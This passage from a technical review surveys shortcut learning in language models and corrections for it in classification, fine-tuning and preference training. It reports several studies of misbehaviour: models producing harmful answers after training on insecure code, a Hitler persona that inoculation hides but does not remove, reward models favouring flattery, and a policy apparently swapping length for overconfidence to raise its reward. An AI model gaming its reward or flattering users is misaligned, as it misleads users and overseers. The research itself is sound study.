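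Entanglement is an interesting idea for a diagnostic, but it isn't a reason to skip a correction until somebody repeats the experiment with more shortcuts and seeds. The penalty's gain is exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, which would be a remarkable coincidence for separate training runs. An appendix mentions three more seeds, but it gives no separate accuracies for them, and the curves in its plots are labelled "illustrative". The entanglement values plotted during training are also in much the same range for the speaker prefix as for word overlap, roughly 0.1, although the penalty helped only with overlap. The prefix wasn't harmless either, since Llama still did 14 points worse without it.

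### What an adequate test would contain

None of these studies combines everything needed to judge whether a method makes a model more reliable. An adequate test would measure several artefacts, including some that the method did not target. Splitting the test data by each artefact, as Mikula and colleagues did, takes little work. Studies that do this should report accuracy on both groups as well as the gap between them, because the gap also shrinks when a model merely gets worse on the easier group. Planting an artefact that the people applying the method don't know about would reveal the kind of switch that Ravichander and colleagues found.

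Every method, including ordinary training, would need several runs. About six are enough to detect a five-point difference on the whole of HANS, but detecting a ten-point difference on its most variable category takes around 30. Results should include the spread as well as the average, since a method that reliably avoids the worst runs may be more useful than one with a slightly higher average.

Researchers should also test on ordinary out-of-distribution datasets, to detect methods that do well on HANS by rejecting entailments or ignoring useful clues. They should use several datasets, preferably with different sources and annotator instructions, so that the datasets are less likely to share the training set's artefacts. They should choose all settings before looking at any of the test results.

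Finally, each method should be compared with ordinary training on the same amount of data. If a method adds 500 edited pairs to the invented dataset, the baseline should get 500 new pairs written in the usual way. Edited SNLI data lost its advantage in this kind of comparison. For a new loss, the baseline should get the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort, since longer training alone raised BERT's HANS score more than focal loss did. The amount of data can matter more than the correction. In Singh's experiments, after ordinary training with the capital-letter clue in 99% of examples, Llama scored 49.0% on film reviews without the clue in one set of runs and 69.6% in another. The second set apparently had five times as much training data, and the difference between the scores is twice the gain from the entanglement penalty.

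## Large language models fine-tuned on biased data

Researchers tested most of the corrections described so far on BERT and RoBERTa, which have at most a few hundred million parameters. Much larger models now do the same tasks, often by following a written instruction, without task-specific training. They are far better at inference, but fine-tuning on biased data can still make them rely on shortcuts.

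Results from two test suites in 2024 had already suggested that increasing model size alone would not stop models from relying on shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested six kinds of shortcut. Larger models were more likely to use them, whether or not the prompt included a few solved examples. Asking a model to reason before answering reduced its reliance on shortcuts.

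Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built subtler artefacts into their data, such as formal language paired with certain emotions. When they reversed that pairing in the test data, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 30.2%. They also tested three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that greater size did not ensure robustness.

### Evidence from current models

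The most recent results, from November 2026, are more encouraging. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, asked eight large models to label NLI pairs after deleting every noun. People find many such pairs difficult or impossible to label, but a clue such as "not" survives the deletion. To compare models, the researchers calculated how much of its above-chance performance each one kept:

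$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{no nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here s is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33% with three labels. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 73% therefore keeps 70% of its accuracy above guessing.

The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI, which has fewer clues in its hypotheses. Size made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on the two datasets (43% and 38%).

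The models might have seen MultiNLI in pretraining, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions to avoid its best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", the order reversed in all seven models they tested. Clues in the small words can explain this pattern, but memorisation can't. The exact figures are less certain, because a single volunteer labelled most of the pairs and the two kinds of hypothesis differ in length.

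However, a model that relies on "not" when the nouns are missing does not necessarily rely on it when it can read the whole pair. On complete pairs, the models scored 98% to 100% in the MultiNLI style and 93% to 98% without the clues. No model's scores differed by more than five points, so these models can mostly do the task without the shortcut.

None of them had been fine-tuned for this test, and fine-tuning on biased data can change the result. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. Gender agreed with occupation in 95% of the training examples and disagreed in 95% of the test examples. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of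 the other; guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.27 or 0.38, depending on the training loss, compared with 0.94 after training on balanced data. The models could therefore do the task, but they learned to rely on gender when it predicted occupation in the training data.

### Three training methods compared

The effect of biased data may also depend on the training method. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses responses marked as good or bad.

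They built nine training sets and put the artefact in either 10% or 90% of the examples, which gave 162 fine-tuned models. In some sets, the good responses contained an irrelevant word or date that the bad ones lacked. Others covered too narrow a range, for example arithmetic problems whose answers all lay between 1 and 5. These are the accuracies on broader tests, averaged over the three model sizes, with 10% and then 90% biased data:

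| Task and artefact | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, irrelevant words | 55.1 / 56.7 | 77.5 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 80.7 |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 / 64.3 | 78.7 / 77.9 | 80.0 / 75.1 |
| Document questions, irrelevant words | 46.6 / 46.9 | 30.5 / 30.7 | 31.1 / 30.6 |
| Document questions, irrelevant date | 39.9 / 42.3 | 31.1 / 30.2 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
| Document questions, answer late in the text | 43.9 / 32.0 | 30.5 / 30.1 | 30.2 / 29.0 |
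| Document questions, always "no answer" | 46.5 / 10.8 | 30.9 / 28.4 | 30.7 / 20.0 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 / 32.9 | 40.1 / 37.1 | 38.4 / 39.9 |

On the two remaining instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero at both levels.

The preference methods did better in mathematics, and supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions. More biased data often did no harm, and in one case supervised fine-tuning improved by ten points. The large drops came when the training answers covered too narrow a range. After supervised fine-tuning on data in which 90% of the answers were "no answer", the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0%, a larger drop than the smaller models had.

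The differences between methods are weak evidence about robustness, because most of these differences are already present with 10% biased data. Supervised fine-tuning also ran for three epochs instead of one, with a learning rate four to seven times as high. The preference methods may have kept more of Llama's arithmetic skill because they changed the models less. A model can also learn an artefact without losing accuracy, because an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct. These results do not show that preference training is safe from artefacts, and the preference data themselves often reward irrelevant features such as length.

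### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting, which two groups proposed in October 2025, changes the training prompts but keeps the biased examples and the loss. During training, researchers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they omit that instruction when the model is in use. For the invented dataset, each training prompt might include the statement that hypotheses with "not" are contradictions. The model can then associate the pattern with the instruction instead of learning it as a general rule.

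In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had ratings of 3 or 4, and all other reviews had ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the link. Tags in each prompt listed the subjects the review mentioned, which made the shortcut easier to learn. One inoculation prompt read "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

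Over at least ten training runs, the best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost to the biased data. Even the worst did substantially better than training the model normally and telling it only at test time to rate reviews regardless of category. Prompts that wrongly named food or shoe size worked much less well, so the gain didn't come just from changing the prompt between training and testing.

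In a harder version, food was the misleading subject and the prompts had no tags, so the correlation was less visible. Inoculation still did significantly better than all the baselines. But the inoculation prompt again described the correlation correctly, so this version doesn't test whether the method works on an unknown artefact.

Wichers and colleagues offer a rough model of the mechanism. Let T measure how strongly a model shows a trait, such as relying on "not". The training data reward a level T*, and the untrained model shows the level T_prompted when the instruction asks for it. The change in the model's behaviour under an ordinary prompt is then

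$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T^{*} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

where k measures how far training with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose the data reward a reliance of 0.8, and the model starts at 0.1 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. If k is 1, inoculated training raises reliance from 0.1 to 0.2, whereas ordinary training raises it to 0.8.

The formula implies that a good prompt should bring out the unwanted trait before training. Across the prompts tried on the restaurant data, how strongly a prompt brought out the trait had a correlation of 0.90 with the final result. The formula also implies that if a prompt brings out the wanted trait, it will suppress that trait too. In a small test, asking for playful responses stopped a model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy.

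Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a similar explanation. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

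The method therefore works only if someone knows the artefact well enough to describe it. To choose among prompts, they also need a way to measure how much a model relies on the artefact, and a model that follows the instruction before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits, perhaps because the models refused. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance on data without the unwanted behaviour, so using the method when an artefact is wrongly suspected should do little harm.

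Later results are less favourable. In one comparison from *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), plain inoculation lowered the leakage of the unwanted behaviour in a Qwen model from 0.89 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model kept only 19% of the wanted behaviour, compared with 90% without inoculation. Rewording the inoculation prompts preserved 72% of the wanted behaviour but left leakage at 0.65. In an OLMo model, plain inoculation did not change leakage.

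Some prompts can also still trigger the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. In an experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training data led models to identify themselves as Hitler. After inoculation, the rate was 0% without a system prompt but 90% with the inoculation prompt. The restaurant model likewise relied more on ambiance when prompted to at test time. A user who happens to mention the pattern might bring the shortcut back.

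### Finding the artefact automatically

UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, looks for artefacts that aren't known in advance. A language model is given 5,000 examples without their labels and proposes patterns as code. Each pattern must predict a label in two separate parts of the data. The pipeline then checks examples whose label goes against the pattern. In the invented dataset, it would check whether a classifier labels more entailments as contradictions when they contain "not" than when they don't. A second, causal check edits the pattern out of texts. The patterns that pass both checks define the groups for a correction.

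To test whether this elaborate search is worthwhile, Ravuru and Srivastava replaced it with simpler ones and kept the correction the same. The correction retrained BERT's last layer on balanced groups from CivilComments, with three runs for each search:

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 | 92.6 |
| Ten most predictive words | 64.8 | 90.4 |
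| Predictive words that pass the statistical test | 68.2 | 90.5 |
| Language model's proposals, untested | 65.1 | 89.7 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 | 91.0 |

These are good baselines because they differ from UNMASK only in the search. The ten most predictive words were all insults, which are relevant to toxicity, whereas UNMASK's patterns covered six of the benchmark's eight identity groups. However, UNMASK's advantage depends on the correction method. With product of experts, the list of predictive words gave 69.3% and UNMASK gave 66.0%.

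UNMASK cannot find artefacts that are hard to express as code, such as a writer's style. The researchers tested its causal check and corrections only on BERT and RoBERTa. UNMASK is a promising way to find artefacts in a dataset, but these results don't yet show whether its corrections work on large models.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the artefact in the model's weights. Their method, GRASP, uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable update to each frozen weight matrix:

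1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Break each update down into directions of decreasing strength, and record the strongest one as a pair of vectors, u and v.
3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again, removing the part of each gradient g that lies along that direction:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

The model can still use whatever it learned along that direction in pretraining, but the second round of fine-tuning adds almost nothing to it.

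The researchers tested it on data that cause unwanted changes outside the task. Training on insecure code or bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and they found that financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts shifted a model's politics. The task scores below measure how well the model learned what was in the data, so in the first two cases a high score is not desirable in itself:

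| Training data and model size | Side effect, ordinary / GRASP | Task score, ordinary / GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32 billion | 59.1% / 0.0% harmful answers | 93.9 / 92.3 out of 100 |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5 billion | 2.5% / 0.6% harmful answers | 2.28 / 2.28 out of 5 |
| Reddit financial advice, 1.5 billion | 0.473 / 0.397 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.77 / 0.99 out of 5 |

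The baselines for insecure code are strong and include methods that use labels to find the unwanted direction. The best such method from earlier work had a task score of 87.3. In the medical test, a competing method that acts on the model's activations left a higher rate of harmful answers (1.1%) but had a higher task score (2.85). The financial result is less impressive because the model scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning. None of the baselines uses reweighting or inoculation prompting.

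It's also doubtful that GRASP would work on an ordinary dataset artefact. Its proof assumes that the unwanted factor pushes the model in the same direction in every example and affects it more strongly than the task does. In the invented dataset, 200 of the 1,000 pairs contradict the "not" rule, and the strongest direction could just as well represent inference, in which case removing it would harm performance on the task.

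*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) covers more typical artefacts and suggests that reliance on them comes instead from the weakest directions of the fine-tuning update. Sun and Troitskii fully fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MultiNLI, FEVER, Quora and CivilComments, then kept only the strongest 5% to 20% of the directions in each update. This narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that follow the artefact and those that go against it by 23% to 68%, with less than two points of accuracy lost.

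The two findings may both be right, since an attitude that runs through every example should leave a stronger trace than a clue that often fails. The form of fine-tuning also matters, because Sun and Troitskii's controls with LoRA did not show the same benefit. Their method needs no artefact labels to cut the update, but they chose how much to cut by measuring the gap on test groups defined by the known artefact. Without those groups, a user would not know how much of the update to remove, or from which end.

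### Correcting predictions after training

Someone who can't retrain a model can still correct its predictions. The method of Matton and colleagues, counterfactual test-time augmentation, edits each input so that it shows every possible value of a known shortcut. For a biography, one version describes a man and another a woman, with the same career. The model classifies both, and the method averages its predictions:

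$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s(x)\,M(x_s)$$

Here x_s is the version with shortcut value s, M is the model's predicted probability and w_s is the weight. The result no longer depends on the gender in the original text, as long as the weights don't depend on it either.

The best weight for each version is the probability, in the training data, that a biography with that career content belonged to a person of that gender. The trained model doesn't reveal this. Suppose it gives one biography a probability of 0.90 of describing an attorney when the subject is a man and 0.50 when she is a woman. Two quite different training sets could have produced the same model:

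| | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Men among attorneys | 75% | 90% |
| Men among paralegals | 25% | 50% |
| Correct weight for the male version | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Correct average prediction | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The second set would also contain more attorneys. Unlabelled test biographies may not show which set is right, because they don't give the share of attorneys and the link between gender and occupation may have changed since training. If gender and occupation are unrelated in the test data, both explanations fit the texts equally well.

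Equal weights give 0.70 here, which is slightly wrong in both cases. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights rank examples as well as the best weights, although the probabilities may be inaccurate. They also estimate weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works if the model has learned the distribution of the training texts and the edited texts differ only in the shortcut. Their final method, Select-CTTA, uses those estimates if three checks on unlabelled data support them, and equal weights otherwise.

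They compared it with fine-tuning on balanced data, using the biographies and a second task in which the model judges a mathematical solution. There, the shortcut was a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". These are the AUROC values when the test reverses the training correlation:

| Method | Mathematics, trained on all text | Biographies, trained on all text | Mathematics, trained on labels only | Biographies, trained on labels only |
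|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Estimated weights | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Averaging ranks examples about as well as balanced training in three of the four cases. In the fourth, mathematics with training on labels only, balanced training is clearly better and has less than half the average calibration error (0.07 against 0.16). Averaging also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. On the mathematics task, these models followed the stated opinion so closely that their AUROC was 0.11, and equal weights raised it to 0.61.

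Training-time repair and averaging both require someone to know what the shortcut is. Training-time repair also needs labelled data and access to the model, but it doesn't increase the computation per input afterwards. Averaging needs neither labelled data nor access to the model, but it requires one prediction per shortcut value for each input and, for the biographies, edits by another language model.

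Averaging also works only if an editor can change the shortcut without changing the correct label, as with a name, a pronoun or a stated opinion. This rules out the invented dataset, because removing "not" from "The museum is not open today" changes its meaning. Balanced training data can include that sentence under both labels, with a different premise for each.

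## Artefacts in preference data: reward models and preference optimisation

Developers train chat models partly on preference data, which consist of pairs of responses to a prompt, each pair labelled with the better response. These data have artefacts too, and the consequences can be worse than in classification. A classifier that relies on the word "not" mislabels some sentence pairs, but if a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, a chat model trained to maximise those scores will write longer answers to everyone.

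A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training fits the scores to the labels by assuming that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers then train the chat model, or policy, to write responses with high scores, and penalise it for moving too far from its starting point (the reference policy). This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO skips the separate reward model. If π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, it minimises

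$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. Each of the two terms acts as an implicit reward for one response.

In both reward modelling and preference optimisation, anything the two responses share cancels out. An artefact in preference data is therefore a difference between the responses that predicts the label, such as greater length, more formatting or more agreement with the user. These features are harder to judge than the word "not" in a hypothesis, because extra length can carry useful detail and a list can be easier to read. One way to test whether people value a feature is to change only that feature and ask them whether they still prefer the response.

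### Evidence from the training data

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one response in a pair had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Earlier work had found that length is correlated with the labels in preference datasets.

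They then tested what models had learned. A language model rewrote responses to add one feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions had gone through the same rewriter. For each of five features (length, structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user), three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. A reward model can thus learn a strong preference from a modest imbalance in its training data.

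The gap between models' and people's preferences varied by feature. Models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of those pairs. The reward models favoured agreement with the user slightly less than people did. Three proprietary chat models acting as judges showed the clearest excess preference for agreement, choosing the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

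### Two routes to a spurious preference

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain how DPO learns such preferences. They analyse a log-linear policy, which gives a response a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where φ is a list of the response's features and θ their weights. Some features are real (c), meaning that they determine quality, and the others are spurious (s). DPO is then a logistic regression on Δφ, the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. As long as the differences in score are small, the solution satisfies

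$$\Sigma\,\tilde{\theta} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

where θ̃ is the change in the weights from the reference policy. With one real and one spurious feature, the spurious weight is

$$\tilde{\theta}_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

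The formula includes both causes of spurious reliance. The first is the mean difference, μ_s, which is positive if preferred responses are longer on average. The second is Σ_cs, the correlation between the spurious feature and the real one. This correlation can produce a spurious weight even when preferred responses are not longer on average. In that case, a positive correlation makes the weight negative, so the model favours short responses.

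The two terms can also cancel. Take two invented datasets of 1,000 preference pairs in which one response is always better and one is always longer. Score each difference as 1 if it favours the preferred response and −1 if it favours the rejected one:

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the better response is preferred | 900 | 900 |
| Pairs where the longer response is preferred | 800 | 800 |
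| Pairs where the better response is also the longer one | 740 | 875 |
| Learned weight on quality, in units of 2/β | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Learned weight on length, in units of 2/β | 0.28 | 0 |

In the first dataset, length helps to predict the label even when quality is known. In the second, longer responses win only because they tend to be better. The model can measure quality directly, so length does not improve its predictions.

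Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" not zero, so it can still be zero through exact cancellation. This exception matters more than "generically" suggests, because it covers every case where the labels depend only on real features that the model can measure fully. Real data probably don't meet that condition, because annotators may like length for its own sake, and a model that can't check whether an answer is correct may use length as a substitute.

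More data from the same source don't help, because μ and Σ describe the source and not the size of the sample. If the same annotators labelled 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000, the longer response would win about 8,000 times and the weight on length would still be about 0.28. Moya and colleagues split the policy's error in use into two parts. The error from estimating the weights on a limited sample shrinks as the dataset grows, but the error from a change in the spurious pattern does not. To a first approximation, the change in the DPO objective is

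$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde{\theta}_s\left(\mu_s^{\text{use}} - \mu_s^{\text{training}}\right)$$

so the spurious weight does no harm while the pattern holds. If longer responses stop being the preferred ones, the policy gets worse in proportion to the weight it learned.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues address the problem by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. They choose each tie's winner at random and train on the ties with DPO, as they do with any other pair.

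Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One response is "Canberra" and the other is "The capital city of Australia is Canberra". If both are equally good, a model that gives the longer one a probability of 0.8 of winning has an average loss of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.8 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.2 \approx 0.92$$

over the two possible labels. The lowest possible loss is 0.69, at a probability of 0.5, so training pushes the model towards indifference to length. It exerts no push on the weight for quality, because the two responses don't differ in quality.

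Ties need random labels, because if the shorter response always won, the model would learn to prefer short answers. Even with random labels, ties weaken a shortcut without removing it. If the longer response wins 800 of 1,000 pairs, adding 1,000 ties would lower its win rate from 80% to about 65%, so a model that had only length to go on would still favour the longer response. Adding 600 pairs in which the shorter response really is better would instead balance the labels, but someone would have to find or write them.

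In the simplest version of the theory, where all spurious features vary equally and independently, the spurious weight falls to at most this fraction of its old value:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ₀ and σ² measure how much the spurious features differ within ordinary pairs and within ties. If half the data are ties and σ² equals λ₀, the weight is halved. If σ² is instead five times λ₀, the weight falls to a sixth of its original value, so the most useful ties are those that differ most in the spurious features.

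The theory assumes a log-linear policy, small differences in score and ties that match exactly in quality. The experiments relax these conditions. In a small neural network, ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the spurious pattern was reversed. For language models, Moya and colleagues wrote descriptions of hotels whose true value depends on price, distance and rating. Features such as the building's age and the size of the lobby went with value in the training data but didn't affect it. The ties were only approximately equal in value and made up 70% of the training mix. Accuracy was as follows:

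| Training | Pattern holds | Pattern removed | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| DPO with ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

This is a large gain with no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, a model that ignores the spurious features should do about equally well in the last two columns, and the tie-trained model did almost four points better when the pattern was reversed. Training on ties may have overcorrected slightly, making the model prefer older buildings and smaller lobbies.

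The main practical difficulty is making ties, and how to construct good ones on a large scale is an open problem. A developer who knows the artefact can edit it in existing responses, and one who only suspects several artefacts can vary length, style and formatting in turn. Moya and colleagues say that the method doesn't require identifying the spurious features, but they knew all of them in their hotel experiment.

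### Choosing which ties to add

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and the effect grows as the probabilities move away from 0.5. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then choose ties according to how it scores them.

They compare two selection rules. Influence selection estimates how much each tie would reduce spurious reliance, accounting for how the other weights would adjust. It requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. Margin selection takes the ties on which the model most strongly prefers one response, which requires only running the model. They prove that margin selection is the best rule on average among those that use only the model's preferences, if the ties' spurious differences follow a normal distribution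 with the same shape as in the training data.

They tested both on Llama 3.2 1B with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task again used hotels. In the other, a safe response was always preferred to an unsafe one and usually contained more copies of an emoji, a small blue diamond. The ties paired a safe response with the same text without diamonds. With 500 ties, accuracy was:

| Choice of ties | Hotels, pattern removed | Hotels, pattern reversed | Emojis, pattern removed | Emojis, pattern reversed |
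|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.7 | 74.6 | 77.5 | 59.3 |
| Largest margin | 92.9 | 92.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 |

On hotels, the model trained without ties scored only 30.5% when the pattern was reversed. After margin selection, the two hotel scores were almost equal, which is good evidence that the model had stopped using the features rather than learned to use them in reverse. On emojis, the 13-point gap shows that much of the shortcut survived. Margin selection did at least about as well as influence selection on both tasks, and it needs much less compute. Selected ties also did better in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B.

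Using all 2,000 ties raised accuracy on reversed emojis to 75.5% but lowered accuracy on the original pattern from 96.1% to 92.6%. The results also depend on retraining from the start. When Moya, Matlia and colleagues added all the emoji ties to a model that had already learned the shortcut, accuracy with the pattern removed rose from 71.1% to 81.7%. But the model's reliance on the shortcut, which they measured directly as the average squared difference in implicit reward between tied responses, also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7. Retraining from the start lowered it to 0.7. A developer who adds ties to a finished model could get better scores without making the model less sensitive to the artefact.

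### Older methods applied to preferences

Versions of counterfactual pairs, reweighting and bias-only models also exist for preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. Further training on these pairs lowered the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their average score on a general reward-model benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

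Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the last two results to overcorrection. The method makes this likely, because the response with the feature loses in every new pair. The model learns to penalise the feature even if it did not over-reward it before. Ties avoid this by letting each response win half the time.

*RRM* (2025), a method for training more robust reward models, makes neutral pairs without requiring the artefact to be identified. It takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. Neither response answers the prompt, so a reward model that strongly prefers one is probably relying on a feature such as length or style, much as a hypothesis-only classifier does in NLI. But the two responses also differ in content, so the theory of tie training doesn't cover these pairs, and *Selective Tie Learning* didn't test them.

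Other methods change the loss. *DynaCF* (2026) gives less weight to preference pairs that are sensitive to a shortcut. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) applies product of experts to length bias, with one expert modelling response quality and another modelling the bias.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting a reward model for length leaves its other biases in place, and the policy can still exploit them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this *Reward Bias Substitution*. Ravichander and colleagues saw a similar switch when BERT moved to a hidden artefact, but with a reward model the switch may appear only once a policy starts optimising the corrected reward.

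They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score from a Skywork reward model minus a penalty of λ for every 100 tokens. They ran three values of λ with four seeds each and then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions:

| Penalty λ | Average length in tokens | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Average stated confidence | AUROC of confidence |
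|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% | 0.65 |

Responses became shorter, as intended, but with the stronger penalty the model gave more wrong answers on TriviaQA. It was also more confident in its answers, and its confidence predicted their correctness less well. The model trained without a penalty did about as well as the original, so the penalty caused these problems.

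Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy replaced length with confidence as a way to raise its reward. Reward models tend to score confident answers highly, so dropping hedges raises the score as well as saving tokens. This is plausible, but they didn't measure whether the policy relied more on confidence after the penalty. Accuracy also fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only four, so something else may have contributed to the fall. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

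Length is also linked to other biases. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore also encourage flattery, although in the GRPO experiment the model didn't give in to users' objections significantly more or less often.

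### Why audit data cannot settle the question

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of prompts and responses, called audit data. A policy trained with that reward model produces different responses, and their features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from audit data can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every audit response is known.

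Their proof uses an example with three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit data the features are uncorrelated, so every audit score is the same whichever policy will later use the reward. If training penalises distance from the reference policy with strength β, and the features are normally distributed in that policy's own responses, removing length changes the trained policy's averages by

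$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\text{cov}(\text{length, confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\text{cov}(\text{length, quality})}{\beta}$$

The covariances are those in the reference policy's responses. If its longer responses tend to be better, for example, rewarding length had also been raising quality, and removing that reward lowers it. Four reference policies give four outcomes:

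| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Effect of removing length | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Quality rises, confidence stays the same | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Quality rises, confidence changes | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Quality falls, confidence changes | Bias substitution |
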